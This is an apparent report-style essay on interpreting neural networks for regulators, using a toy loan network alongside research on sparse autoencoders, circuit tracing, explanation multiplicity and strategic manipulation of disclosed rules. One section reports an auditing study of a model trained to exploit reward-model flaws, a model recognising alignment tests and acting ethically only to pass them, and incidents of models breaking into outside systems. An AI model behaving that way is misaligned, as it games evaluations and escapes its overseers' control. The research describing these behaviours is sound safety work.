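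The scheme fails when more than one fact applies to the same applicant. If an applicant is both self-employed and recently divorced, the rows add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and both checks come out at half strength. If all three facts apply, the rows cancel and the units hold 0 and 0, the same values as when none apply. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together. Someone who studied only unit 1 would see it rise for the self-employed and fall for two groups with no obvious connection.

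In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. He works at the interpretability startup Goodfire and had helped find the early examples. He now thinks the unit that responded to cats and cars was detecting a V shape that both have. Counting each unit's positive and negative activity separately, he estimates that about 90 per cent of units in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. An automated study he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7 per cent of units interpretable.

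The following month, his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of unit activity in a newer Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. They then had AI agents write short descriptions of individual units. Using a description, another model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether a passage would activate the unit. However, the test compared activating passages with random text, which is easier than telling apart two passages on similar subjects. Tigges and colleagues accept that some units do mix meanings.

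Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, and other researchers have doubts about it. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work. Both sides could be partly right, because researchers could know what each unit responds to and still not know how thousands of units combined to refuse one loan.

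### Sparse autoencoders

If units do mix meanings, researchers need a way to separate those meanings. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that converts the units' activity into a longer list of numbers, most of which are zero. Researchers call the items on the list features. In the example, the autoencoder would take in two numbers and produce three, one for each fact.

Nobody tells the autoencoder what the facts are. It learns by trying to rebuild the original activity from its list, and training minimises

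(error in the rebuilt activity)² + *λ* × (sum of the features)

where *λ* sets how much a short list matters compared with an accurate one. For the recently divorced applicant, the list 0, 1, 0 rebuilds −0.5 and 0.87 exactly. So does the list 1, 2, 1, because adding one of each row changes nothing. But the features on that list sum to 4 instead of 1, so training favours the simpler list. Researchers then read passages in which a feature is active and give it a name, such as "recently divorced".

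The same preference for short lists can mislead them. Suppose the autoencoder has room for a fourth feature. When an applicant is both self-employed and divorced, one combined feature makes a shorter list than two separate ones, so the autoencoder may learn the combination. The "self-employed" feature then stays at zero for self-employed applicants who are divorced. An auditor who used it to count the self-employed would miss these applicants without any warning. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists this problem, known as absorption, among the field's standard pitfalls.

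### Changing the activity to test an explanation

A feature or unit may be active during a decision without affecting it, so researchers test for an effect by changing its activity and observing the output. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs, copy one part's activity from one run into the other, and measure how much the output changes.

We can patch the loan network by hand. For the refused applicant, the income unit outputs 0 and the debt unit outputs 0.1. For an approved applicant with the same debt and an income of 0.9, the income unit outputs 0.3 and the debt unit again outputs 0.1. Copying the approved applicant's income unit output into the refused applicant's run raises the score to 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, which is enough for approval. Copying the debt unit output changes nothing. An analyst would conclude that the income unit explains the refusal.

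Another analyst might use an approved applicant with an income of 0.5 and a debt of 0.3, whose income unit has a value of 0.2 and whose debt unit has a value of 0. Copying only the income unit now raises the score to 0.1, and copying only the debt unit raises it to 0. The refused applicant gets the loan only if the analyst copies both, so this analyst would conclude that the refusal involves both units. Neither analyst has made a mistake, because the answer depends on which approved applicant they use for comparison, as it does with Shapley values. This is true even though both analysts can see every number in the network.

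### Tracing one answer through Claude

A circuit is a part of a network's internal connections said to carry out a particular behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that researchers need circuits because each feature describes one part of a network's activity in isolation, while most behaviour comes from many components working together across layers.

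*Circuit Tracing*, published in March 2025 by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a method for tracing such connections. The researchers trained a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but imitates the calculation a layer performs instead of rebuilding the layer's activity. They replaced the original units with it to make a more readable "replacement model", and then drew an attribution graph for each prompt. The graph's points are active features, and its lines show how much each feature contributed to the next.

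For the refused applicant, the attribution graph of the loan network would be very small. Debt adds 0.6 to the debt unit and the constant subtracts 0.5, leaving 0.1, so the debt unit lowers the score by 0.1. The graph leaves out the income unit because it is off. The graph traces this run accurately, but it doesn't show that an income of 0.9 would have won approval. An attribution graph covers only one run of the network, and a small change to the input can switch on parts that the graph left out.

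Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic's customers were using at the time. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas fed features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. There was also a shortcut from Dallas towards Austin, so the model seemed to be using two routes at once.

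The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested their interpretation on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, it answered Sacramento. They had named and grouped the features before measuring these effects, so the names are less likely to be guesses fitted to the results. In about half of the poems they studied, features for a rhyming word were also active before Claude began the line that ended with that word.

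These are real discoveries about a commercial model, but the researchers acknowledge that their method misses a lot. It gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. For a smaller research model, Ameisen and colleagues' best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50 per cent of test prompts, which excluded those the original had got wrong or been very confident about. To study a given prompt, they add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly. But nobody can interpret the corrections, and matching outputs don't prove that both models reached them the same way.

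The graphs are also large. The researchers remove the less important points, which typically leaves a tenth of them and explains 20 per cent less of the behaviour. A graph may still have hundreds of points and tens of thousands of lines, which a person then has to group by hand.

The graph does not explain attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between words. When the smaller model completed an acronym for the invented "National Digital Analytics Group", the graph showed almost no influence from the word "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mattered mainly by directing the model's attention, which the graph treats as fixed. If a bank's language model refused someone after focusing on one line of a bank statement, the graph could show what the model did with that line but not why it focused there.

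Outsiders can at least try the method. In May 2025, Anthropic's *open source circuit tracing* (2025) introduced free software that draws these graphs for popular models with public weights. But the method succeeds on a quarter of prompts, so a bank couldn't use it to promise every refused applicant an explanation.

### Many explanations of one small network

Because a circuit leaves out most of the network, several different circuits may reproduce the same behaviour, a problem that the table of four formulas doesn't have. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested how often this happens in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

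They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A person could calculate this in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether either "A without B" or "B without A" holds. These methods always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps, so a network using one would work differently inside from a network using the other.

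Méloux and colleagues tested every circuit by deleting the rest of the network and running what remained. They found 85 circuits that computed the function perfectly. The units in each circuit could be consistently interpreted as logical steps in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 interpretations. They also worked in reverse, taking two candidate procedures and searching for places in the network where changing the activity had the effects each procedure predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each procedure.

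In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the evidence allows only one value for it. The explanation of this network was not identifiable by the field's own standards of evidence. The median number of circuit interpretations also grew with network size, from 38 with two units in each hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't leave only one either.

These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may behave differently. Networks that had to learn several functions at once had fewer valid explanations, at least up to four functions, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. That gives some reason for hope about language models, which have to do far more than four things. But the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

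It is also debatable whether an explanation must be unique. Two formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is convenient. An engineer who wants to change a model's behaviour can likewise use any explanation that predicts the effect of the change. An official who has to decide whether a provider's account is true has a harder task, because two honest experts could file incompatible accounts that both pass every test.

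### Circuits as documentation for the AI Act

A circuit might seem ideal evidence for the account of a system's general logic that Annex IV requires, or for an explanation under Article 86. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether two competent analysts studying the same model with the same software would file compatible statements about it.

The model was GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 connections between its components by the software's count. The task was to complete sentences such as "After Ana and Tom had lunch, Tom handed the bill to", where the right answer is Ana. Interpretability researchers have studied this task in this model for years, so it should be a favourable case.

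An analyst who searches for a circuit has to make several choices, such as how to switch off a connection, how to measure the damage, and how many connections to keep. Mahale identified seven choices, took every option from a published implementation, and combined the options into 18,480 configurations. He fixed the analysis plan before the main run. One search method crashed every time, which left 15,840 configurations. The rule for selecting connections produced a circuit in 7,561 of these and none in the other 8,279.

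A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement for the people overseeing the system. It recorded whether the behaviour was mainly in the early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or widely distributed. Mahale didn't use a language model for this step, because variation in its output would have affected the results.

He measured how often two statements differed:

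*F* = 1 − Σ *n*(*n* − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)]

Here *N* is the number of statements and each *n* is the number that make a particular claim. For instance, if four of ten analysts make one claim, three make a second and three make a third, then *F* = 1 − (12 + 6 + 6)/90, or 73.3 per cent. Mahale's result was almost the same, 73.2 per cent. The most common claim, that a widely distributed circuit lay mainly in the early layers, made up 41.1 per cent of the statements. The second most common, at 28.5 per cent, was that a sparse circuit lay mainly in the late layers.

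Some pairs differ only on the circuit's size, which is less serious than disagreeing about where it is. Mahale therefore repeated the calculation in several ways:

| Comparison | Pairs that differ |
|---|---|
| Layers and size | 73.2% |
| Layers and size, with the measure of damage standardised | 59.4% |
| Layers only | 57.3% |
| Layers only, between circuits of the same size | 27.1% |

More than a quarter of pairs conflict even in the most favourable comparison. Mahale also tested statements written to explain to the affected person which part of the input mattered. In the simplest version, which had only two possible answers, 39.5 per cent of pairs still differed.

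The circuits did contain some information. Among the real circuits, 27.1 per cent of pairs disagreed about the layers, compared with 38.2 per cent among random circuits of equal size. Without the control for size, random circuits looked more consistent than real ones, but only because very large random ones touch every component and so always produce the same statement.

Mahale checked which sentences each circuit completed correctly, and found that two circuits agreed hardly more often than chance would predict, given how accurate each was. This weakens the possible defence that the circuits look different but do the same thing. However, about a third of the 7,561 circuits had just ten connections, and the smallest circuits were right only about half the time, no better than guessing between the two names. A careful analyst might refuse to file a circuit that performed so badly, so real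 experts could disagree less than Mahale found. Real analysts would also tend to choose popular settings, while the study gave every combination equal weight.

His statements are also cruder than anything a sensible provider would file. An official would learn almost nothing about a system's logic from "mainly in the early layers", even if every analyst agreed on it. But a more detailed statement would give analysts more to disagree about, and in the study, adding detail increased disagreement.

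Mahale recommends that a provider declare in advance which settings a competent analyst could defend, run the analysis with each of them, and report what share support the filed claim. He calls a claim "filable" if that share reaches a threshold. The loosest threshold he considered was 80 per cent, and the most common statement reached about half that. A regulator could instead dictate every setting. Two analysts would then agree, but only because they had followed the same instructions, and other reasonable instructions might have led them both to a different claim.

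The study covers one small, old model and one task. Mahale planned to repeat it on another model, Pythia-160m, but had not done so when he published in August 2026. His percentages may not apply to other systems, but the test would, and a provider that wants to rely on a circuit should have to pass it.

### A call for audit guidelines

Lan and colleagues describe such a disagreement between two peer-reviewed studies, which gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. Other researchers later showed that both were partly right, and that their results couldn't be compared because they used different methods. This is a normal way for science to progress, but a hospital or bank can't wait years to find out which explanation to believe.

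Lan and colleagues want the field to develop standards for auditing its own experiments. They propose a public platform where researchers could post failed replications, criticisms and partial results that don't merit a paper. Researchers would develop guidelines from these discussions, and a tracking system would record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on. Biologists did something similar when they agreed on the minimum information a researcher must report about a gene-expression experiment.

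Some of the guidelines they suggest are simple enough for an inspector to use already:

- Run the method on a network with random weights. If it still produces a convincing explanation, the explanation is worthless.
- Test the explanation on cases the researchers didn't choose, and report the failures.
- Change the activity that supposedly causes the behaviour, and check that the behaviour changes.

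Lan and colleagues warn against treating such a list as proof of quality, and think nobody should rely on an audit system until people have tested it in practice.

### Teams in search of a hidden objective

An investigator may not need a complete explanation to find something wrong. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a language model the secret aim of exploiting flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model learned about these flaws from invented documents, which claimed, for example, that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. Further training rewarded it for exploiting some of the flaws, and it then exploited others too.

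Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the aim, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and carefully chosen questions. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not find the aim.

Access clearly helped, but the experiment doesn't show how much interpretability contributed. The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and that data included the documents about reward models. The restricted group had only one team, so luck or skill could also have made a difference.

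*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that addresses part of this uncertainty. It uses two copies of a language model, one trained to turn internal activity into a written description and the other to rebuild the activity from that description alone. The better the rebuilt activity matches the original, the more information the description must contain. In a test where AI agents investigated deliberately misaligned models, agents with this tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without access to those models' training data.

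The descriptions are easy to read, which calls for care because training rewards them for accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly require them to be true or to mean what a reader would take them to mean. The researchers therefore confirmed their main findings by other methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so.

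### Detecting one property

Whether a model recognises a test is a much narrower question than how the whole model works, but the answer can matter a great deal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes what happened when Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0 per cent, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers identified a pattern of internal activity associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. This showed that the perfect score was misleading, although it didn't explain how Sonnet 4.5 makes decisions.

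The simplest detector is a probe, which multiplies the activity of many units by a set of weights, adds the results and flags the case if the total is high enough. The checks for self-employment and divorce in the two-unit example work this way. To build a probe, researchers collect cases that have the property and cases that don't, and fit the weights to tell the two groups apart.

A bank that never asks applicants their ethnic origin could use a probe to find out whether its language model infers it from their letters. If the probe can recover ethnic origin from the model's activity, the information is there, but the model may not use it. To test that, the bank would have to suppress the activity that carries the information and see whether any decisions change.

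For a regulator, the great advantage of a detector is its measurable error rate. An inspector can run it on 1,000 cases with known answers and count the misses and false alarms, and another inspector can repeat the count. Inspectors can't score an explanation of a whole language model this way, because nobody has the correct explanation to compare it with. A detector that tests well on one population may still fail on another.

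A detector also finds only what someone thought to look for. Researchers in the pneumonia project found the asthma rule by reading a whole model, and nobody would have thought to build a detector for it.

### New aims at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress with experiments on current models. The Sonnet 4.5 investigation is one of the paper's examples of interpretability solving a practical problem.

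Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change over the following year. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main goal had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into readable parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now favours work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, because full understanding has proved difficult and the need for practical tools has grown.

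Part of that need arises because written reasoning has become less useful as evidence. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic also has to investigate real incidents, such as its models breaking into outside systems, and the conclusions often depend on what a model was representing internally when it acted. Anthropic now runs monitors on models in use, based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

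A full explanation may still be possible. Both teams chose their new aims partly because they want results soon, and Goodfire has taken the opposite approach. But the AI Act's main duties for credit scoring start in December 2027, within the period Lindsey's team is planning for. A bank that uses a large language model shouldn't count on having a complete explanation of it by then, though it could have a few detectors for specific faults, with error rates it has measured on its own applicants.

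## When meeting one demand makes another harder

The demands on a learned model can conflict. If a bank explains why it refuses loans, some people will change the figures it measures without becoming better borrowers. If it retrains its network on newer loans, the explanations it has already sent may stop being true. If it uses only models it can explain, its predictions may be somewhat less accurate. A bank can reduce all three problems, partly by dividing the work between a network and a simpler program.

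### Moving a debt for a week

The refused applicant has an income of 0.5 and a debt of 0.6, and the bank truthfully writes that a debt of 0.3 would have been low enough. The applicant's sister takes on half of the debt for a week. The applicant gets the loan, then takes the debt back. The network was trained on borrowers who really owed 0.3, and their repayments are a poor guide to this applicant's.

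Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children do better at school when their parents own more books. A school could choose pupils by counting books, but parents who knew this could fill an attic with books nobody reads. The paper models the problem as a game in which an institution first publishes a rule, then each person changes their data if approval is worth more to them than the money or effort the change takes. The institution does well if its decisions fit what people were like before the changes.

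Suppose a loan is worth slightly more than €300 to each applicant, and hiding 0.1 of debt for a week costs €100. At an income of 0.5, the network accepts debts of up to 0.3, so applicants who owe between 0.3 and 0.6 will hide enough to qualify. A bank that foresees this can require people with this income to report no debt. Those who owe up to 0.3 will then hide all of it, those who owe more will find that too expensive, and the bank will lend to the people it originally wanted to accept.

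But an applicant who owes 0.3, whom the bank wanted to approve all along, now has to spend €300 on hiding the debt. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the social burden as the average of such costs across everyone who deserves approval. They proved that, for a broad class of costs, guarding against manipulation can't make an institution's decisions more accurate without raising this burden. The burden can also fall hardest on disadvantaged groups. For example, an applicant without a rich sister to help hide a debt for free has to pay a lender or lose the loan.

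In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) measured how disclosing a decision rule affected its performance in an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. Their app recorded how people used their phones, much as some lenders' apps do, and offered them money if it guessed, for example, that they had a high income. Telling people how the rule worked cut the predictive performance of ordinary models by 23 per cent on average. The researchers also paid people to change particular habits, to learn how hard each one was to change. Text messages were easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing communications easier than incoming ones. A rule that accounted for these differences lost only about 8 per cent of its performance when disclosed.

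This suggests that much of the damage came from relying on habits that were easy to fake. But the habits hardest to fake were complicated, such as how much the length of a person's calls varied. A rule that is hard to manipulate may therefore be harder to explain.

Banks often respond by keeping their rules secret. Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy is a robust solution, because rules leak and outsiders can work them out from past decisions. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, found that secrecy can backfire. In their model, people who can't see the current rule guess it from earlier ones and still change their data, but in ways that are harder for the institution to anticipate. In some versions of the problem, the worst-case number of mistakes grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is how much weight people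 give to older rules. If *γ* is 0.9, the worst-case number is ten times as high. Real people may not follow the model. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) cites evidence that their manipulation is far from fully rational.

Disclosure does much less harm if the easiest way to satisfy a rule is to become a better borrower. Someone who pays off a debt has more money left for the new loan's instalments, unlike someone who transfers the debt to a relative for a week. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, argue that distinguishing improvement from gaming requires a causal model, which past correlations alone don't supply. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020), in *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, designed a way to choose counterfactual explanations that encourage people to improve, and tested it on lending data.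 However, their method leaves the choice of explanation with the bank, which has its own interests.

A simpler remedy in this case is for the bank to train its network on each applicant's average debt over the past year instead of their debt on the day they apply. A week at 0.3 would lower the refused applicant's average only from 0.6 to about 0.594. The target in the letter would then be an average of 0.3 over a year, which applicants would welcome less but find much harder to fake.

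### The same accuracy with different refusals

Suppose the applicant does pay their debt down to 0.3, but meanwhile the bank retrains its network and the constant in the debt unit moves from −0.5 to −0.2. The income unit gives 0.2 and the debt unit now gives 0.1, so the score is 0.1. The bank refuses the applicant again, even though the new network may be as accurate as the old one.

The same training data can usually fit many different networks. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that one training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary tests but behave differently in use. Some of the paper's networks for detecting eye disease differed only in the random numbers used in training, yet their accuracy varied much more on images from a type of camera missing from the training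 data than on ordinary test images.

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) describes a rule of thumb that two independently trained models disagree about as often as each one is wrong. If the old and new networks each misjudge 100 of 1,000 applicants, retraining would change about 100 decisions, correcting about 50 mistakes and making about 50 new ones.

The problem isn't always this large. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, compared readable models that predict reoffending and found that similarly accurate ones agreed far more than the theoretical minimum. Where the models disagree, they suggest giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of them assigns. A bank could likewise approve anyone whom at least one of several equally good networks would approve. Nobody would then be refused a loan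 because of which network the bank chose, but the bank would probably have some extra defaults.

Retraining a model can change the main reason for a decision even when the decision stays the same. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports a test on 10,000 simulated loan applications in which several inputs, such as salary and bonus, were closely related. For 43.2 per cent of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason varied among 25 retrained models. On real loans from the company Lending Club, the ranking of related inputs was stable, because one input in each pair mattered much more than the other. So a bank would need to test its own data to find out whether it has this problem.

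The paper's remedy is to average the attributions from many retrained models. With 25 models, every simulated applicant got a stable main reason, although in 12.3 per cent of cases several kinds of income tied for first place. But an average over 25 models doesn't describe the one that refused the applicant, and EU law requires the bank to explain the procedure "actually applied". The bank could solve this by basing the decision itself on the average of the 25 scores. The Shapley values of an averaged score are the average of the separate Shapley values, so the explanation would be both stable and faithful, but the bank would have to run and document 25 models.

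Models that read text have a similar problem. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) trained 200 copies of a language model for each task, changing only the random numbers used in training. They kept copies that were equally accurate and compared their explanations for texts that all of these copies classified the same way. The explanations hardly varied when the task was to tell sentences containing "John" from sentences containing "James". When the task was to tell sentences with "John" from sentences without it, the explanations for sentences without it varied much more, because the explanation method can only highlight words that are present. A bank might have this problem if its model refused an applicant for not mentioning a steady job.

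Banks have to keep retraining their networks, because a network becomes less accurate as applicants change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces the same problem with medical devices that use AI, and lets their makers file a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes the changes it intends to make and how it will retrain and test each new version, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without applying again.

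These plans help with auditing, because the maker has to fix the tests before anyone knows the results. They help less with case-level predictability. A new version can meet every target for patients as a group and still give one patient a different answer than the previous version did.

A bank could add to a plan like this a limit on how many individual decisions an update may change. Before each update, it would run the old and new networks on a fixed file of applications and hold back the update if more than, say, 2 per cent of the decisions changed. It could also promise that if applicants make the change named in their refusal letter within six months, it will use the old network to judge their new application. Applicants could then rely on the letter when making plans. But the promise would also give them six months to find someone to hold their debt, so the bank would still need to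 use the yearly average.

### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Readable models lose little accuracy on most tables of data, but they often lose a lot on images and free text. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine should not give up accuracy for explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers still aren't sure why lithium steadies the moods of people with bipolar disorder. Doctors were right to use both drugs because they had evidence that they worked.

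London also warns that plausible explanations have misled doctors. A well-known case from the 1980s supports him. Doctors gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which predicted sudden death. A trial then found that patients taking the drugs died more often than those taking a placebo.

Two papers from 2021 raise similar doubts about explanations of medical AI. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam discuss heat maps, which highlight the parts of an X-ray that most affected a network's answer. The map shows where the network found something important but not what it found there. The doctor has to guess, and will tend to guess something medically sensible. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue that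 explanations fitted to a black box afterwards give only a false sense of understanding. Both groups would prefer regulators to insist on thorough testing rather than explanations.

However, the comparison with medicines sets a high standard of evidence. A drug trial gives the treatment to some patients and not to others, then compares them. High accuracy on old records is much weaker evidence, as the asthma rule in the pneumonia project showed. Banks also never find out whether the people they refused would have repaid. To learn that, a bank would have to lend to some of them at random, which few banks would want to do.

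Even a perfect trial wouldn't settle what the bank owes the people it refuses. A patient can decline lithium and wants the same thing as the doctor prescribing it, but a loan applicant has no say in the bank's choice of network and may want to contest the result. In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need to know the rules that govern them so that they can speak up for their own interests and hold decision-makers to account. Accuracy is no substitute for that knowledge. A network that marks people down for living in a poor area might predict defaults very well, and applicants could still object that the bank shouldn't use their address at all.

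In *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) identify seven kinds of cost that explanations impose, including the cost of creating and storing logs. They think explanations are socially useful only when the total benefits exceed the total costs. Comparing costs and benefits is a sensible way to decide how much a film recommendation service should explain. It suits loans less well if Vredenburgh is right, because a right to reasons would be worth little if a bank could cancel it by showing that explanations were expensive. But it is still useful for deciding how detailed the reasons should be. London's argument is strongest where everyone agrees on the goal and success is measurable, as in detecting a tumour.

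### Stricter standards for machines than for judges

Human decisions are opaque too. In 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the researchers secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the switch, and many gave reasons for choosing a face they had just rejected. A loan officer's explanation for refusing a loan could be just as unreliable.

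Zerilli, Knott and colleagues drew on this kind of evidence in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) to argue that many people hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard. People explain their decisions to one another in terms of beliefs, aims and reasons, and Zerilli and colleagues think algorithms should generally have to provide explanations at that level, but not of their internal workings. Günther and Kasirzadeh replied in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022) that a double standard is justified in some situations, such as automated transport.

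There are good reasons to expect more from a bank's network than from its staff. A flaw in the network affects every applicant, not just those who see one prejudiced loan officer. Loan officers can also answer questions and reconsider their decisions, and they have careers to lose. But an examiner can run a network a thousand times with only the address changed, which wouldn't work with a loan officer who remembers the first application. Because networks are easier to test, it is reasonable to demand much more testing of them than of people, but it doesn't follow that they must also come with a complete account of their internal workings.

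### How finance staff rank the demands

For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed twenty people who work with AI in finance, most of them in Europe. Each ranked accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed, then explained the order. They generally treated accuracy and compliance as conditions that any system must meet. Ease of understanding decided whether colleagues would adopt a system, and cost and speed set practical limits. Some ranked compliance low because they took it for granted, so the rankings alone would have been misleading.

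Two interviewees from one bank believed that European supervisors don't allow black boxes such as neural networks in decision-making. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act bans them, but a bank that believes they are banned will act as if they are. Another interviewee described a complex scoring model in Asia that used signals such as how often customers logged in to an app. It helped the bank expand its credit card base by 40 per cent. His business colleagues couldn't follow the model's SHAP plots because they were used to regression coefficients. He translated the plots into descriptions for them by hand.

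The interviews can't show how common these views are, and the researchers didn't analyse the rankings statistically. But the interviews suggest that few banks will accept an explainable model that performs badly, or an accurate one they can't defend to a supervisor. This makes it attractive to combine a network with something people can read.

### A network that reads and a rule that decides

In one such design, a network extracts facts and a written rule determines the decision. A language model could extract an applicant's income and debt from payslips and bank statements. The bank would then approve the loan if income minus debt were at least 0.2. Applicants who know their own finances could predict the result, and the bank could retrain the language model without changing the rule.

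How the model reads the documents remains opaque. If it mistakes the sale of a car for a month's salary, the rule will use the wrong income. But the applicant can recognise this error if the bank sends them the extracted figures. An inspector can also compare a sample of those figures with the documents and measure the error rate. These checks work best for facts with a right answer. If the model instead reported how "reliable" an applicant seemed, the network would again be making most of the decision.

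Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, propose a related design for drug factories. When something goes wrong in production, a written process determines each step, and a language model does any reading the step requires. For instance, the model must classify a fault as minor, major or critical, and a critical fault requires a report to the regulator. The surrounding software can ensure that the model picks one of the three categories and that nobody skips a required report, but it can't check whether the model picked the right category. Rombach and colleagues present this as a research agenda and acknowledge that the checks that are easiest to verify catch the least.

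### A network inside a proven guard

A bank can also put a few lines of ordinary code around a network that is too large to verify. The code might refuse everyone whose income is no higher than their debt, approve everyone with an income of at least 0.8 and a debt of at most 0.3, and leave the rest to the network. An engineer can prove that these limits hold whatever the network does, even after it is retrained.

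If applicants were spread evenly over the square of possible incomes and debts, the guard would decide 56 per cent of cases and the network 44 per cent. The network's decisions would remain as opaque as before, and they would include those on the borderline applicants who most need an explanation. The guard also creates new boundaries that people can exploit. Someone with an income of 0.8 and a debt of 0.31 can have the guard decide their case instead of the network by moving a tiny debt.

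A guard also needs a safe action to fall back on. A bank can always refuse a loan, which protects its money, but a family may lose their home as a result. A system that advises pilots on avoiding collisions may have no single piece of advice that is safe in every situation, so its guard would have to be nearly as capable as the network. A guard also fails if its inputs are wrong.

### A readable copy of a network

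Distillation trains a simple model to copy a network's outputs instead of learning from the original data. This can work better than training the simple model directly. Loan records are noisy, but the network gives identical applicants the same probability, which is easier to learn from. The bank can also use the network to score as many invented applicants as it likes. In 2017, Frosst and Hinton distilled a network that recognised 99.2 per cent of handwritten digits into a kind of decision tree that recognised 96.8 per cent. A similar tree trained directly on the digits recognised 94.5 per cent.

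Suppose the bank distils its loan network into the rule that income minus debt must be at least 0.2. If the bank then replaces the network with this rule, anyone can follow the whole calculation, but it remains unclear why the network learned that cutoff. The rule may also inherit the network's faults, although an auditor would find them easier to spot.

The bank might prefer to keep the more accurate network and use the rule only to explain it. The bank would then refuse an applicant with an income of 0.95 and a debt of 0.7, but if the applicant did the subtraction in the explanation, they would find that they had passed.

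## What an inspector could verify

An inspector can confirm what a bank's neural network decided in a particular case, how often it is wrong about a stated group of applicants, and whether a different address would have changed a decision, all without understanding how the network works. Nobody can yet confirm that a large model has no hidden fault, even with full access. Inspections can also fail for simpler reasons. New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023, but few employers publish them, and the city's reviewers missed problems that other reviewers found in the same documents.

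### Turning a claim into a test

Suppose the bank claims that its network treats men and women equally. Before testing this, an inspector needs to decide what the claim means, what evidence could prove it wrong and what access that evidence requires. They should also ask whether a second inspector doing the same work would reach the same finding.

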